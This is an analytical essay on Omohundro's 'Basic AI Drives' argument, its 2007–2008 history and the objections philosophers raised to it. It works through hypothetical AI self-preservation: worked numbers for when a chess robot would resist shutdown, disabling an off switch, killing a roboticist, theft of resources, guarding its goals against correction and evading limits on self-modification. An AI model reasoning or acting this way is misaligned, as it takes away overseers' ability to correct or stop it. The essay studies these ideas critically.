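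At Foresight, Omohundro added a reason for such a system to write down its utility function. Doing so takes few resources and makes circular preferences impossible, because every outcome has a number. The three cities would need U(San Francisco) > U(Palo Alto), U(Berkeley) > U(San Francisco) and U(Palo Alto) > U(Berkeley), and no three numbers satisfy all of these. Omohundro concluded that designers should choose the utility function first, because the system will eventually choose one for itself if they leave it unspecified.

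He also argued that the theorem would apply to far more than the self-improving machines that a few companies were trying to build. Any AI with goals would benefit from improving itself, because one improvement makes all its later actions more effective. Forbidding it to edit its code might not prevent this, because it could build a separate system with the new design, hire someone outside to act for it, or run improved code as data inside the old program. By this reasoning, every sufficiently powerful AI will improve itself and so become more rational. The argument assumes that the AI has goals that extend into the future, since a program whose only goal is to finish its present calculation gains nothing from improvements that take effect afterward.

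### Dividing resources

Omohundro described a rational machine as a device that turns resources into expected utility. It can get more utility by using its resources better, not losing them, acquiring more or finding new uses for them. These four methods correspond to the drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity.

He connected efficiency with a rule he called the resource balance principle. A body, for example, has limited room for a heart and lungs, and enlarging either helps. If a little more space would help the heart more than the lungs, some of the lungs' space should go to the heart. The division is best when a little extra space would help both equally.

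Suppose that h is the space for the heart, l is the space for the lungs, and the usefulness of the body is

U = 2√h + √l, with h + l = 100

An extra unit of space is worth about 1/√h to the heart and 1/(2√l) to the lungs. The best division makes these equal, so √h = 2√l and h is four times l, which gives h = 80 and l = 20. Each organ would then gain about 0.112 from another unit, and U is about 22.4. With an equal division, U would be only about 21.2. The heart would gain 0.141 from another unit and the lungs 0.071, so moving space to the heart would raise U.

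At Stanford he derived the principle from two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. Each runs faster with more memory, but every extra unit helps less than the one before. Total running time is shortest when an extra unit would save either program the same amount of time. He compared this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures match.

The principle depends on these diminishing returns. If usefulness were h² + l² instead, an equal division would still give both organs the same marginal return, but it would give the lowest possible total, 5,000, compared with 10,000 for giving everything to one organ. The principle is familiar in economics, and Omohundro acknowledged that economists and ecologists had studied particular cases of it. His contribution was to apply it to every level of a machine's design.

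Omohundro used the example of memory, which is useful to a rational machine only if it improves later decisions. The machine should keep a detailed record of what it learned from meeting a tiger, compress less useful memories or merge them into a general model, and forget what will never matter again. Omohundro thought the same rule could determine which ideas should have short words and which theorems are worth proving.

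The rule also applies to thinking. A machine that plans its actions could also plan its planning, and so on without end. Omohundro replied that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than more thinking, so the machine acts. But estimating when it has reached that point also takes thought, so a real machine would probably need a rough rule for when to stop.

### The four drives

To become more efficient, the machine would eventually change its hardware as well as its code. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most of this heat by running a calculation forwards, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards, so that it erases almost nothing. Omohundro expected machines to adopt such methods, to build themselves out of precisely placed atoms and to replace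 physical things with virtual ones wherever that used fewer resources. He said he didn't cherish the trend towards the virtual.

Omohundro argued for a self-preservation drive by claiming that most agents assign the lowest possible utility to a future in which they no longer exist. This is roughly right for a chess machine that counts only the games it wins itself. It is less convincing for a machine whose goal is world peace, which would surely rank being switched off in a peaceful world above running through a war. Such a machine would normally have some reason to survive, but not enough to do "almost anything", in Omohundro's words. At Foresight he instead based the drive on resources, arguing that losing them usually makes goals harder to reach, so a machine will defend what it has, including itself. He also expected a machine to keep spare copies of its utility function in safe places.

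Omohundro's most unusual suggestion for self-defence was "energy encryption". A strong machine might conquer a weak one to take its free energy. To deter this, the weak machine could scramble an orderly source of energy, such as starlight, in a way that only it knew how to reverse. If attacked, it would destroy the key, leaving energy the attacker could not use, so the attacker would do better to trade. The scheme would not protect the weak machine's matter or the space it occupied, and it would fail if the attacker stole the key first.

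Omohundro traced most of the frightening scenarios to acquisition. He argued that a chess machine with a long enough future would try to get a spaceship, because most matter and energy is in space. At Foresight he said that unless designers built in respect for property, a machine would consider theft, fraud and breaking into banks as ways to get resources. He compared such machines to corporations that exist only to make a profit, and warned at the Summit that the first three drives together could produce something like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath".

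Omohundro thought society could restrain machines like this, as it restrains most human sociopaths, by making crime unprofitable. If a machine would gain 100 units from a theft but has a 50% chance of being caught and penalized 250 units, its expected result is 100 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so it does not steal. This works only if someone can catch the machine and impose the penalty, and he doubted that ordinary humans would be strong enough. He proposed that other AIs should do it, under a kind of constitution that it was in everyone's interest to obey.

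Creativity, the drive to find new subgoals that increase utility, was the most hopeful of the four drives and the one Omohundro explained least. At the Summit he said that music, love and poetry could arise from it, even though they do not seem economically productive. He didn't explain why a machine that wanted to win chess games would find poetry useful. At Foresight he listed art, music and love among the things people might lose, because they are not necessarily efficient and more efficient agents might displace those who care about them. Both could happen, since a machine might invent many new things without inventing anything people value. Creativity is therefore a weak reason for optimism unless the utility function already gives weight to human concerns.

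### Does an agent that wastes nothing have to maximise?

At the Summit, Omohundro said that he had reformulated the economists' proofs in terms of vulnerabilities. In the two later talks, he credited the economists themselves with the result, a theorem that an agent that does not maximise expected utility can lose resources for no benefit. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes claims of this kind in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). In the usual argument, as he describes it, theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one worse than another available to it, unless it acts like an expected utility maximiser. Advanced AI will not pursue such strategies, the argument goes, so it will act like a maximiser. Thornley denies that any such theorems exist.

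The existing theorems start from axioms about preferences. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford who named Omohundro's 2007 paper as one of his inspirations, listed four in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like the one around San Francisco Bay. Continuity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C if A is likely enough, but will keep B if C is likely enough. Independence means that a preference for A over B doesn't change when both come with the same chance of getting C instead. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Turning this into a result about waste requires showing that breaking each axiom would leave the agent worse off.

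Completeness causes the most trouble. A machine might care about both winning chess games and proving theorems but have no rate of exchange between them. It would have no preference between winning 100 games and proving a certain theorem, or between winning 95 games and proving it. It would not be indifferent either, because then it would have to be indifferent between 100 games and 95, and it prefers 100. The machine might trade 100 games for the theorem and then the theorem for 95 games, losing five games for nothing. But it can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and never accepting anything worse. After giving up 100 games, it would refuse the 95 and keep the theorem, so it would waste nothing even though its preferences are still incomplete.

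Omohundro had anticipated part of this objection. At Foresight he acknowledged that the theorem requires the agent to be able to compare all outcomes, but argued that a system might face a choice between any two of them and would have to choose. Bales's approach gives some support to this reply. Because he wants to predict what AI systems will do, he treats preferences simply as dispositions to choose, and under that definition a machine that always chooses always has a preference. He suspects that the case for completeness succeeds in this setting.

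But a machine that has to choose need not have a stable ranking of its options. The chess machine refuses 95 games if it once had 100, and might accept them if it didn't, so its choice depends on its past. It can still be described as a maximiser if its utility function covers whole histories instead of games and theorems, but that description is much less useful for predicting what it will do next. Omohundro's reply therefore shows that the machine will do something in every situation, but not that one stable ranking of outcomes determines everything it does.

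Bales found a different gap at the continuity axiom. He said nobody has produced an argument that violating it leads to guaranteed loss. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a million, or any smaller one. The agent gets something for its penny each time, though its behaviour may seem odd. Bales thought one could drop the axiom or keep it as a simplifying assumption. The gap does little harm to the case for self-preservation, because if C is being switched off, such an agent would try harder to survive than an ordinary maximiser.

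### How thoroughly would a machine repair itself?

Even if every vulnerability is harmful, a machine might not remove them all. Bales pointed out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member's own preferences are circular. On a board of three, for example, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X. Companies face strong competition, yet many keep voting this way. Presumably the circular preferences seldom do much harm, or voting has advantages that make up for it.

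A vulnerability does harm only if some situation triggers it. That situation need not involve a clever opponent, as Omohundro's example of the bird shows, but most possible situations never happen. His principle of balancing resources implies that a machine should stop looking for vulnerabilities when the search uses more resources than it saves. Suppose a circular preference would waste 100 units of resources, but has only a one in a thousand chance of ever mattering. The expected loss is 0.1 units, so if finding and repairing the flaw takes 1 unit, a rational machine leaves it alone. If rivals can read the machine's code and look for the flaw, the chance might rise to one in twenty, which would raise the expected loss to 5 units and make the repair worthwhile.

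Bales observed that repairing circular preferences can also conflict with what the machine wants now. The traveller between the three cities can break the circle by creating a successor that prefers Berkeley to Palo Alto. That successor might then use fuel to get from Palo Alto to Berkeley, which the traveller currently considers worse. Omohundro argued that a rational machine protects its utility function from change, but a machine with circular preferences has no utility function to protect, and its present preferences don't determine which of them it should give up. It might make the repair anyway, because driving in circles is even worse, but Omohundro's argument provides no way to predict what it would want afterwards.

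Bales also doubted that AI systems would necessarily modify themselves to avoid exploitation. He thought that people's efforts to make systems capable, and the selection of those that perform well, would probably reduce the flaws that allow exploitation but not remove them all. Computing power is also a limit, because choosing by expected utility is intractable if the machine describes the world in enough detail. Omohundro recognised this in 2007, when he said at Foresight that being rational with limited computing power was "the central practical question". He put it more strongly in a set of slides for Self-Aware Systems, *Minds Making Minds* (2011), where he wrote that full rationality requires too much computation and that real systems must often be irrational, "but not arbitrarily irrational". This is close to the weaker claim Bales was willing to accept, that pressure against exploitation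 pushes AI towards maximising expected utility but not necessarily very close to it.

### What a utility function rules out

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. Even if the theorem is true and machines do become maximisers, this may tell us nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that one can always assign an agent a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. A creature that only twitches on the ground is a perfect maximiser if it values those twitches and nothing else, and it has no reason to want more matter or to stop anyone switching it off afterwards.

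Apparent vulnerabilities can disappear in the same way. Bales described an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have wanted the fruits in that order, in which case it didn't spend the three pennies for nothing. Omohundro's traveller might likewise enjoy driving. Omohundro defined waste by the agent's own standards, so the route alone doesn't show whether the traveller wasted fuel.

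Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, disagreed with Shah's conclusion. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued that there is a pressure toward such behavior, though not a logical guarantee of it. This pressure is plausible for machines that already have some purpose. If a machine mostly tries to win chess games but sometimes trades in circles, removing the circles leaves it better at winning. The pressure doesn't apply to the twitching creature, which is already doing perfectly well by its own standards. Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted that Shah's argument was technically sound but thought it overlooked an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

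Shah's objection applies less to Omohundro's argument than to one that tries to derive goals from consistency alone. At Stanford, Omohundro described an AI as a system that has goals and acts to make them more likely, so he assumed goals from the start. His 2011 slides state further assumptions, including that utility depends on the environment and that the mind is outside the environment. This excludes a machine that values only its own thoughts, though a machine could still value the movements of its body. The drives require a goal that more time and resources would help to achieve. Bales gave the example of a machine that gets one unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. He thought it arguable that a machine with such an open-ended goal would try to survive and acquire resources.

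A machine like that has these incentives even if it breaks some of the axioms, as long as it can predict that being switched off would mean fewer wins and can act on that prediction. Omohundro needed the theorem for machines that nobody had designed to pursue a goal. He expected self-improvement to turn them into maximisers, and the objections weaken this part of his argument most. A machine that starts out as a collection of habits might remove the wasteful ones and still have no goal that a spaceship would help it achieve.

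## The argument of "The Basic AI Drives"

Omohundro posted "The Basic AI Drives" on his website under the date 30 November 2007, aiming to present the argument "in as direct a way as possible". The post now links to a version he revised on 25 January 2008 and mentions publication in February, so he must have edited it later. The printed paper is on pages 483 to 492 of the AGI-08 proceedings, according to the computer science bibliography dblp (*AGI 2008*). It may differ from the online text. Omohundro told his audience in Memphis that his website had a number of additions to the paper, according to the transcript of his short talk (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The organisers of AGI-08 warned that authors' own copies might differ from the published ones.

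The ten-page conference paper had little room for the mathematics of the longer paper Omohundro had posted in October. He had revised the longer paper on 21 January, only four days before the conference paper, so the two probably differ more because of their readers than because he changed his mind. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) wrote that the best traits of self-improving systems could bring peace and prosperity, and that the worst, which he compared to those of psychopaths, could bring widespread destruction. Omohundro (2008) opened the conference paper by asking, "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" He answered that the robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. Because its goal is so innocent, any danger has to come from how the robot pursues it.

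The list of drives changed too. Omohundro had started with efficiency at the Summit, but the paper's abstract starts with self-improvement and ends with efficiency and acquisition. In between, it includes more on how systems protect their goals. Creativity, the most hopeful of the Summit's four drives, appears in neither the abstract nor the Memphis talk. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later restatement, does not make it a separate drive either. Its closest equivalent is a remark that machines will look for new ways to use resources, such as solar and fusion energy.

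### Self-improvement

The argument for a self-improvement drive rests on a point from the 2007 talks, that one improvement makes all of a system's later actions more effective. Suppose the chess robot wins 5 games a day and has 1,000 days left. If it stops playing for 10 days to rewrite its search program, it will then win 5.5 games a day. It loses 50 wins during the rewrite but gains 0.5 × 990 = 495 afterward, so it has a strong reason to go ahead. With only 100 days left, it would gain 0.5 × 90 = 45 wins, fewer than the 50 it loses, and would do better to keep playing. Improvements are most valuable when made early, and a system has less reason to make them when it has little time left.

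A careless rewrite that subtly changed the robot's goal might leave it spending the rest of its existence on something it now rates as worthless. Omohundro inferred that a system will study its own design closely before changing it, so the drive to improve itself also produces a drive to model itself.

Designers alarmed by this might try to prevent self-modification. Omohundro had already argued in 2007 that denying a system access to its own code might not work. In Memphis he also considered giving it a kind of revulsion against changing itself. He expected this to fail for the same reason: the system would still benefit from the improvement and would look for another way to get it, such as a separate program. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature", and thought designers should accept that systems will improve themselves and make sure that the improved versions behave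 well.

Omohundro's argument is convincing when the robot's revulsion applies to only one kind of act. A robot that dislikes editing its own code can still value the wins that a better program would bring. But its utility function could instead give a low value to any future in which it had helped to create a stronger chess machine. Using a separate program would then be as unattractive as editing the code. Such a function would be hard to write, since even reading a chess book makes the robot stronger. This is a reason to expect restrictions to be difficult, but it doesn't show that they are hopeless.

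Human behaviour is mixed evidence for the self-improvement drive. *AI prediction case study 5*, an essay about Omohundro's paper, gives examples of people who do not want to improve themselves in his sense. Many reject high-powered careers, and some sacrifice cognitive ability for other pleasures. The Puritan John Cotton believed that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. The essay argues that if people who seek self-improvement count for the thesis, those who don't should count against it, unless Omohundro's idea of self-improvement is too narrow. Cotton may fit the theory, because he opposed learning out of a belief that it would damage what he valued most. People who reject high-powered careers are better counterexamples, though those whose goal is leisure may have little use for a promotion. Omohundro's main argument concerns machines with definite goals, so the human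 examples can neither prove nor refute it.

### Clear goals and rational choice

Omohundro argued that a self-modifying system has a reason to state its goals explicitly, even if its designers left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. If it can predict some of the effects of its actions, it would recognize that its future versions will modify themselves too, and that they can serve its present goals only if they can tell what those goals are.

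A machine with several goals must decide how much each one counts. Omohundro's example was a chess player that must sometimes choose between chess and checkers. Suppose a chess win counts as 1 and a checkers win as 0.4, and the machine can win either 2 games of chess or 6 of checkers in an hour. An hour of chess is worth 2 and an hour of checkers is worth 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, so the machine plays checkers. If a checkers win counted as only 0.3, an hour of checkers would be worth 1.8, and the machine would play chess. These weights are a simple utility function. The vulnerability argument from Omohundro's 2007 talks explains why the machine is under pressure to choose consistently.

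In Memphis, Omohundro added the condition that a system will remove its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. He also said that a system's overall irrationality often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational, and that the paper discusses at length how such collective agents become rational. In a chess robot, for instance, one component might speed up the processor to improve play while another slows it down to save power. Both do their jobs well, but the robot wastes effort by constantly changing speed. A single utility function would solve this by measuring wins and power on the same scale.

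### Protecting the utility function

A system that judges the future by its present utility function will usually try to keep that function. Yudkowsky had given this reasoning in 2001, and Omohundro made this tendency one of the main drives in his argument. His example in Memphis was an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them at an arsonist's suggestion.

In 2013, Omohundro used the chess robot to make the same point about a harmless change. Someone tries to alter the robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers. If the robot now wins 5 games of chess a day, and would win 3 of chess and 4 of checkers after the change, a new function that counted all wins equally would value the result at 7 a day. But the robot decides by its old function, which counts only chess wins and values the result at 3. Over 1,000 days it would win 2,000 fewer chess games, so it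 has a reason to give up anything less than 2,000 wins to prevent the change.

Omohundro acknowledged three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is also a physical thing, such as data in a computer's memory.

The first exception is a utility function that refers to itself. Omohundro described a system whose utility is the total future time for which the function stored inside it has the value zero. The system does best by overwriting that function with one that always gives zero. This result has high utility under the original function, but the system would then have no preferences, since every outcome would have the same value. Omohundro thought designers would probably not want to build such a system.

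A system might also delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of storage. For example, the chess robot might have a long set of rules for comparing variants of chess that it will almost certainly never play. Using the space for something else would bring 10 more wins over its lifetime. Deleting the rules would lose it 500 wins if the variants did come up, but the chance of this is one in a thousand, so the expected loss is only 0.5 wins and the robot deletes them. This exception only slightly weakens the general claim, because the robot will behave as before in every situation it is likely to meet.

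The remaining exception, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, is about deterrence. A system can add to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even if retaliating harms the system too, and then reveal the new function to possible attackers. For example, a rival might be able to steal resources worth 100 wins to the chess robot. Retaliating would lose the robot another 30 wins and would not get the resources back, so a robot that only counts wins would not retaliate, and a rival that knows this can steal safely. If the robot adds a term that makes retaliation worth 40 wins to it, it would retaliate, and a rival that can inspect the function has a reason to leave it alone. If the change reduces the chance of theft from certainty to 10 per cent, the expected loss falls from 100 wins to 0.1 × 130 = 13. The change is therefore an improvement even when measured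 by the old function. It deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes the robot would retaliate.

These exceptions are consistent with the reasoning behind the drive. A system keeps its utility function unless changing it would score better by that function. How often that happens depends on circumstances, and some of the cases Omohundro described in 2013 sound fairly ordinary. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated one might give up some of its goals to escape destruction, and a criminal one might adopt law-abiding goals to stay out of prison.

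The chess robot, too, would accept checkers if it believed its owner would otherwise scrap it, because three chess wins a day are better than none. People might therefore be able to correct a machine's goals by bargaining with it, but only while they can carry out the threat. The machine would have a reason to take that ability away.

### Wireheading

The chess robot presumably keeps its number of wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its utility function refers to the register, the robot can increase its utility by changing the number without playing. A thousand days of chess would bring the number to 5,000, while a single instruction could set a 32-bit register to more than four billion. Omohundro compared this to experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres refused food and sex and pressed a button instead.

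Omohundro's remedy for wireheading, much the same as Yudkowsky's in 2001, was to make the utility function refer to games won in the world, not to the register. A robot with such a function has a reason to protect the register, because it needs accurate records to choose its methods. If false entries led it to replace an opening that wins 5 games a day with one that wins 4, it would win 1,000 fewer games over 1,000 days. This explains why Omohundro listed the protection of "utility measurement systems" as well as the utility function itself, since someone could make the robot fail at its goal by corrupting the measurements without changing the goal.

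The drive therefore depends on a choice that designers make, and Omohundro's claim that almost all systems will have it is not obvious. A robot learns about its victories only through sensors and records, so designers must specify exactly which events count as victories. In 2013 Omohundro gave his robot the goal of winning games "against good players", which rules out easy wins over beginners. But the robot needs some test of who is good. If its utility function defines good players as those with high ratings, the robot could arrange games against weak opponents with inflated ratings. This would not be cheating by the robot's own standards. Wiener worried in 1960 that designers would choose the wrong measure, and protecting the measure of utility does not solve that problem.

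A robot whose only goal was to have a large number in its register might not be harmless either. Switching it off could erase the number, so it would have a reason to guard the register and its power supply.

### Self-protection and resources

A chess robot has a reason to protect itself because it can't win games if it is unplugged. Omohundro took this argument to an extreme in 2013. If the robot believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because a utility function that counts only chess gives no negative weight to murder. He also expected less violent precautions, such as storing data redundantly, spreading it over several places and guarding against intruders and deception.

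Copies can greatly weaken a robot's drive to protect itself without removing it. A robot with many copies elsewhere loses less when one machine breaks, but Omohundro expected each copy to go on protecting itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Suppose a robot expects to win 5,000 more games, and a copy could win the same number with the same equipment. If the robot is certain of its own goal but only 95 per cent sure of the copy's, letting the copy take over has an expected value of 4,750 wins. The robot would therefore give up at most 250 wins to survive in the copy's place, whereas without a copy it would give up almost 5,000.

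The *Basic AI drives* entry in the LessWrong Wiki describes a case where the drive reverses. If two AIs have the same goals, the weaker one may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the stronger one in control. In the example, a stronger machine that could win 6,000 games with the equipment would have an expected value of 0.95 × 6,000 = 5,700, so the weaker robot would give way.

As in the 2007 talks, the argument for a drive to acquire resources starts from the premise that having more resources helps with almost every goal. Omohundro added in 2013 that a chess robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. He expected systems to acquire resources quickly, so that they could use them for longer and stop others from getting them first. He thought this would also give the systems a reason to explore.

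Omohundro had already warned at Foresight that machines would consider theft unless designers built in respect for property. Even without that respect, a machine might prefer to trade, and he listed trade among the ways it could get what others own. The LessWrong Wiki gives the goal of using as few resources as possible as an exception to the drive to acquire them. A more ordinary exception would be a robot that wants to win a high percentage of its games instead of a large number of them. Once it wins 99 per cent, more hardware can add at most one percentage point, while a robot that counts wins could use the hardware to play more games.

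The argument for an efficiency drive assumes only that the machine could make better use of the resources it already has, so it applies even to a machine that cannot acquire more. Because efficiency gains last, this drive overlaps heavily with self-improvement, which Omohundro listed first.

### The chess robot's decision

A numerical example shows how much depends on the length of time a robot cares about. Suppose that it expects 5 wins a day for 1,000 days, or 5,000 wins, as long as nobody switches it off before it starts. The chance of a shutdown is 0.5. By resisting, the robot can reduce this to 0.1, but the effort costs it 20 wins. The expected numbers of wins are

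do nothing: 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500

resist: 0.9 × 5,000 − 20 = 4,480

Resisting gains 1,980 wins. If the robot cares only about the next 8 days, it can win at most 40 games:

do nothing: 0.5 × 40 = 20

resist: 0.9 × 40 − 20 = 16

Resisting would now lose the robot 4 wins, so it lets people switch it off. With T days ahead of it, the robot gains 0.4 × 5 × T − 20 wins by resisting, so resisting helps only if T is more than 10. The robot is equally intelligent and likes chess equally well in both cases.

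Valuing later wins less has a similar effect. If the robot could run indefinitely but gave each day's wins 10 per cent less weight than the previous day's, its whole future would be worth 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 wins. Resisting would then gain it 0.4 × 50 − 20 = 0 wins, so it would have no reason to prefer either course. If the weight fell by only 1 per cent a day, its future would be worth 500 wins and resisting would gain it 180. A designer could therefore weaken the drive by making the robot short-sighted, but such a robot would also neglect improvements that take time to produce wins.

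The example also shows how designers might have to counteract the drive explicitly. If the utility function subtracted 2,000 for resisting a shutdown, the robot with 1,000 days ahead of it would be 20 wins better off doing nothing. But with 2,000 days ahead, resisting would gain 3,980 wins before the penalty, and the robot would still resist, so the penalty has to grow with what the robot stands to lose. Designers would also have to define resistance broadly enough to include indirect methods, or the robot could avoid the penalty just as Omohundro expected systems to get around a ban on self-modification.

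All of these calculations use the probability of a shutdown. The robot can make them only if it has some representation of itself as a machine that people can switch off and its goal concerns games that will or will not take place in the world.

### Broersen's objection

Jan Broersen argued that chess programs have neither of these things, in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project with funding from the European Research Council. His argument depends on the search space, the set of possibilities an algorithm examines. For a chess program, people define that space as the game of chess. Broersen thought that, strictly speaking, only the people who use such a program have goals. But he was willing to talk as if the program had them too, since AI designers find that useful.

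Broersen's main point was that even these goals have meaning only within the search space. If a program's goal is to reach checkmate by legal moves, threatening the opponent isn't a strategy for that goal at all, not even a poor or undiscovered one. More computing power would let the program examine more positions, but none would include anything outside the game, such as a power cable. He said the same of programs that use neural networks or evolutionary methods, which he regarded as different ways of finding good strategies inside the space.

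He anticipated the reply that designers might extend the search space to actions outside the game. He thought this reply begged the question, because a program that can take such actions will naturally find the tactics Omohundro described. He compared it to teaching chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, and said nobody should be surprised if the drone kills its opponent.

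Broersen was right about ordinary chess programs, and his point also limits what Omohundro could claim about self-improvement. In Memphis, Omohundro said that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on the same design, whatever its architecture, and he included every system that speakers had discussed at the conference. If "powerful" means only having more computing power, his claim is false. A program that searches only chess positions cannot improve its own code, because none of the moves it considers would change that code. But Omohundro also required that a system have some ability to model the future effects of its actions, and his example was a robot that acts in the physical world.

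The best reply to Broersen therefore uses a machine whose task cannot be confined to a game. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It would have an incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is "dead". To do its job, the robot needs to know something about rooms, objects and people who might get in its way. Its designers would supply this knowledge to help it fetch coffee, without intending the robot to protect itself. If it can also work out what its off switch does, its task gives it a reason to disable the switch. This argument does not beg the question, because the designers gave the robot a wide range of actions but not the subgoal of staying on.

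The example of the drone suggests that Broersen would accept this inference and deny only that it should surprise anyone. The remaining dispute is over how wide the search spaces of real machines will be. Broersen doubted that a completely general search space, like the one human intelligence might seem to need, was manageable or even made sense, because it would have to be infinite in so many dimensions. But the drives do not require complete generality. For self-protection, the space needs to include only the possibility of a shutdown and some action that would make it less likely. Designers can leave both out of a chess program without making it worse at chess. It is much harder to leave them out of a robot that works among people, or a program that writes and runs its own code, because nobody can list in advance everything such a machine might do.

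## The first AGI conference, Memphis, March 2008

At AGI-08, Omohundro spoke to people who were trying to build the kind of machine he was warning about. The conference ran from 1 to 3 March 2008 at the FedEx Institute of Technology, part of the University of Memphis. The university and the institute presented it in cooperation with the AAAI, the main scientific society for AI research, according to a copy of the press text on the blog Cyber-Sapiens, *Taking A.I. To The Next Level* (2008).

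The conference grew out of a small AGI workshop that Ben Goertzel helped organise in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Goertzel (2007) promised a larger, more formal meeting and hoped it would help make AGI "a coherent and critical field of research". Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, chaired the conference.

The organisers wanted AI to return to its original aim of building thinking machines, after many years of work on programs for narrow tasks. They preferred papers about projects that already had a theory of intelligence, an engineering plan and some results, though their call for papers also welcomed purely theoretical work. Chess was a standard example of a narrow task. Goertzel said in his opening talk that the chess computer Deep Blue could beat people until the rules changed, according to an attendee's photo captions in Flickr's *All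 Photos Tagged artificialgeneralintelligence*. Many in the room would therefore have thought of a chess machine as harmless and the opposite of what they were building.

### Who came

The organisers advertised the conference on two quite different mailing lists. Goertzel announced it on 26 April 2007 on SL4, which Yudkowsky had founded, and added that non-academics were welcome. The same day, Mary-Anne Williams emailed the call for papers to an academic list on knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts so that programs can reason with them (Williams 2007, *CFP*). Williams was a professor in Sydney and later had a paper at the conference.

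About 130 scientists attended, according to *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro 2009), a web page that includes the transcript of a talk Omohundro gave on 19 March 2008. The press text gave a figure of 100 researchers, most of them with doctorates, from universities and companies, but this may have been a forecast. The hall had more than 190 seats.

Established researchers gave most of the technical talks. John Laird presented Soar, a long-running attempt to model all of human thinking in one program, and the philosopher John Pollock presented OSCAR, a reasoning system. Other speakers came from MIT, the University of Texas and Florida State University.

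The Singularity Institute had fewer but prominent connections to the conference. Goertzel, its director of research, helped organise the event and edited the proceedings with Franklin and Pei Wang of Temple University. Omohundro was on the institute's Advisory Board. He began his talk by mentioning comments from "some people in here", particularly Carl Shulman, which suggests that Shulman, who later worked for the institute, was in the room. AGI-08's programme does not list Yudkowsky as a speaker, panel member or session chair.

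Omohundro was also active in the main conference. He chaired the session on reasoning, which included talks on common sense and on thinking with diagrams, and joined Laird, Wang and Franklin on the panel about future directions for AGI research. The researchers building AGI systems were therefore hearing a colleague's argument, although his paper had little in common with theirs.

### A workshop paper in the conference volume

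According to dblp, the printed proceedings contain 32 full papers and nine short position statements from the main conference, followed by eight workshop papers. Judging by the titles, only one of the 41 main papers was about ethics, Ronald Arkin's paper on military robots. The others dealt with subjects such as language, learning, logic and models of the brain.

Two of the workshop papers were not about ethics or safety. One described OpenCog, a software framework for building AGI, and the other discussed the scientific study of consciousness. Excluding those two and adding Arkin's paper leaves seven papers on ethics or the wider effects of AGI, which take up 63 of the volume's roughly 500 pages. Even this is a generous count for safety, since it includes papers such as J. Storrs Hall's "Engineering Utopia".

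Omohundro gave his paper at the workshop, and IOS Press printed the workshop papers as the last part of the conference volume, so it is correct to list the paper under either the workshop or the main proceedings. The bibliography file for the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook lists it under the workshop, but leaves the word "General" out of the workshop's name. The bibliography site Researchr lists it under the main proceedings.

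The organisers' page of AGI-08 papers is headed "49 Accepted" but lists 50. The extra one is a workshop paper by Natasha Vita-More, which is not in dblp's contents for the printed book.

The organisers wanted final versions of conference papers by 20 December 2007. Unless the workshop had a later deadline, Omohundro's January revision of "The Basic AI Drives" came too late for the book. This is another reason to check which version of the paper one is reading.

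Omohundro had been presenting the drives in public since the Singularity Summit, about six months before AGI-08. AGI-08 led to the argument's first conference publication, which gave later authors a page range to cite. The usual citation, "Omohundro 2008", is therefore too late as a date for the idea.

### Ten minutes on 3 March

The post-conference workshop covered the "sociocultural, ethical and futurological implications" of AGI. Its organisers complained that other meetings on this subject sometimes took too little account of the technical details. They wanted a discussion based on the current state of AGI research, "as represented by the work presented at the AGI-08 conference", according to AGI-08's page about the workshop.

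Omohundro's argument did not fit this plan very well. His claim that powerful systems would converge on one design covered "all the systems we have discussed at this conference" and implied that most of those details would stop mattering. In ten minutes he could only outline his reasoning, and he referred people to the paper for the rest.

The systems at the conference were very different from the machine in Omohundro's argument. Goertzel's group was teaching virtual animals in the online world Second Life. Alexei Samsonovich and his colleagues had designed a tutoring program. Sergey Pankov's paper was the closest to Omohundro's model. It was about approximating AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. But an agent that pursues a reward signal is open to wireheading, so even AIXI does not obviously have the stable goals that Omohundro predicted.

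Omohundro's claim was about what AI systems would become once they were powerful enough. A virtual animal in Second Life would have to turn into a very different program before the claim applied to it. A builder might have disputed that this would happen, and in ten minutes Omohundro had no time to argue that it would for any particular design.

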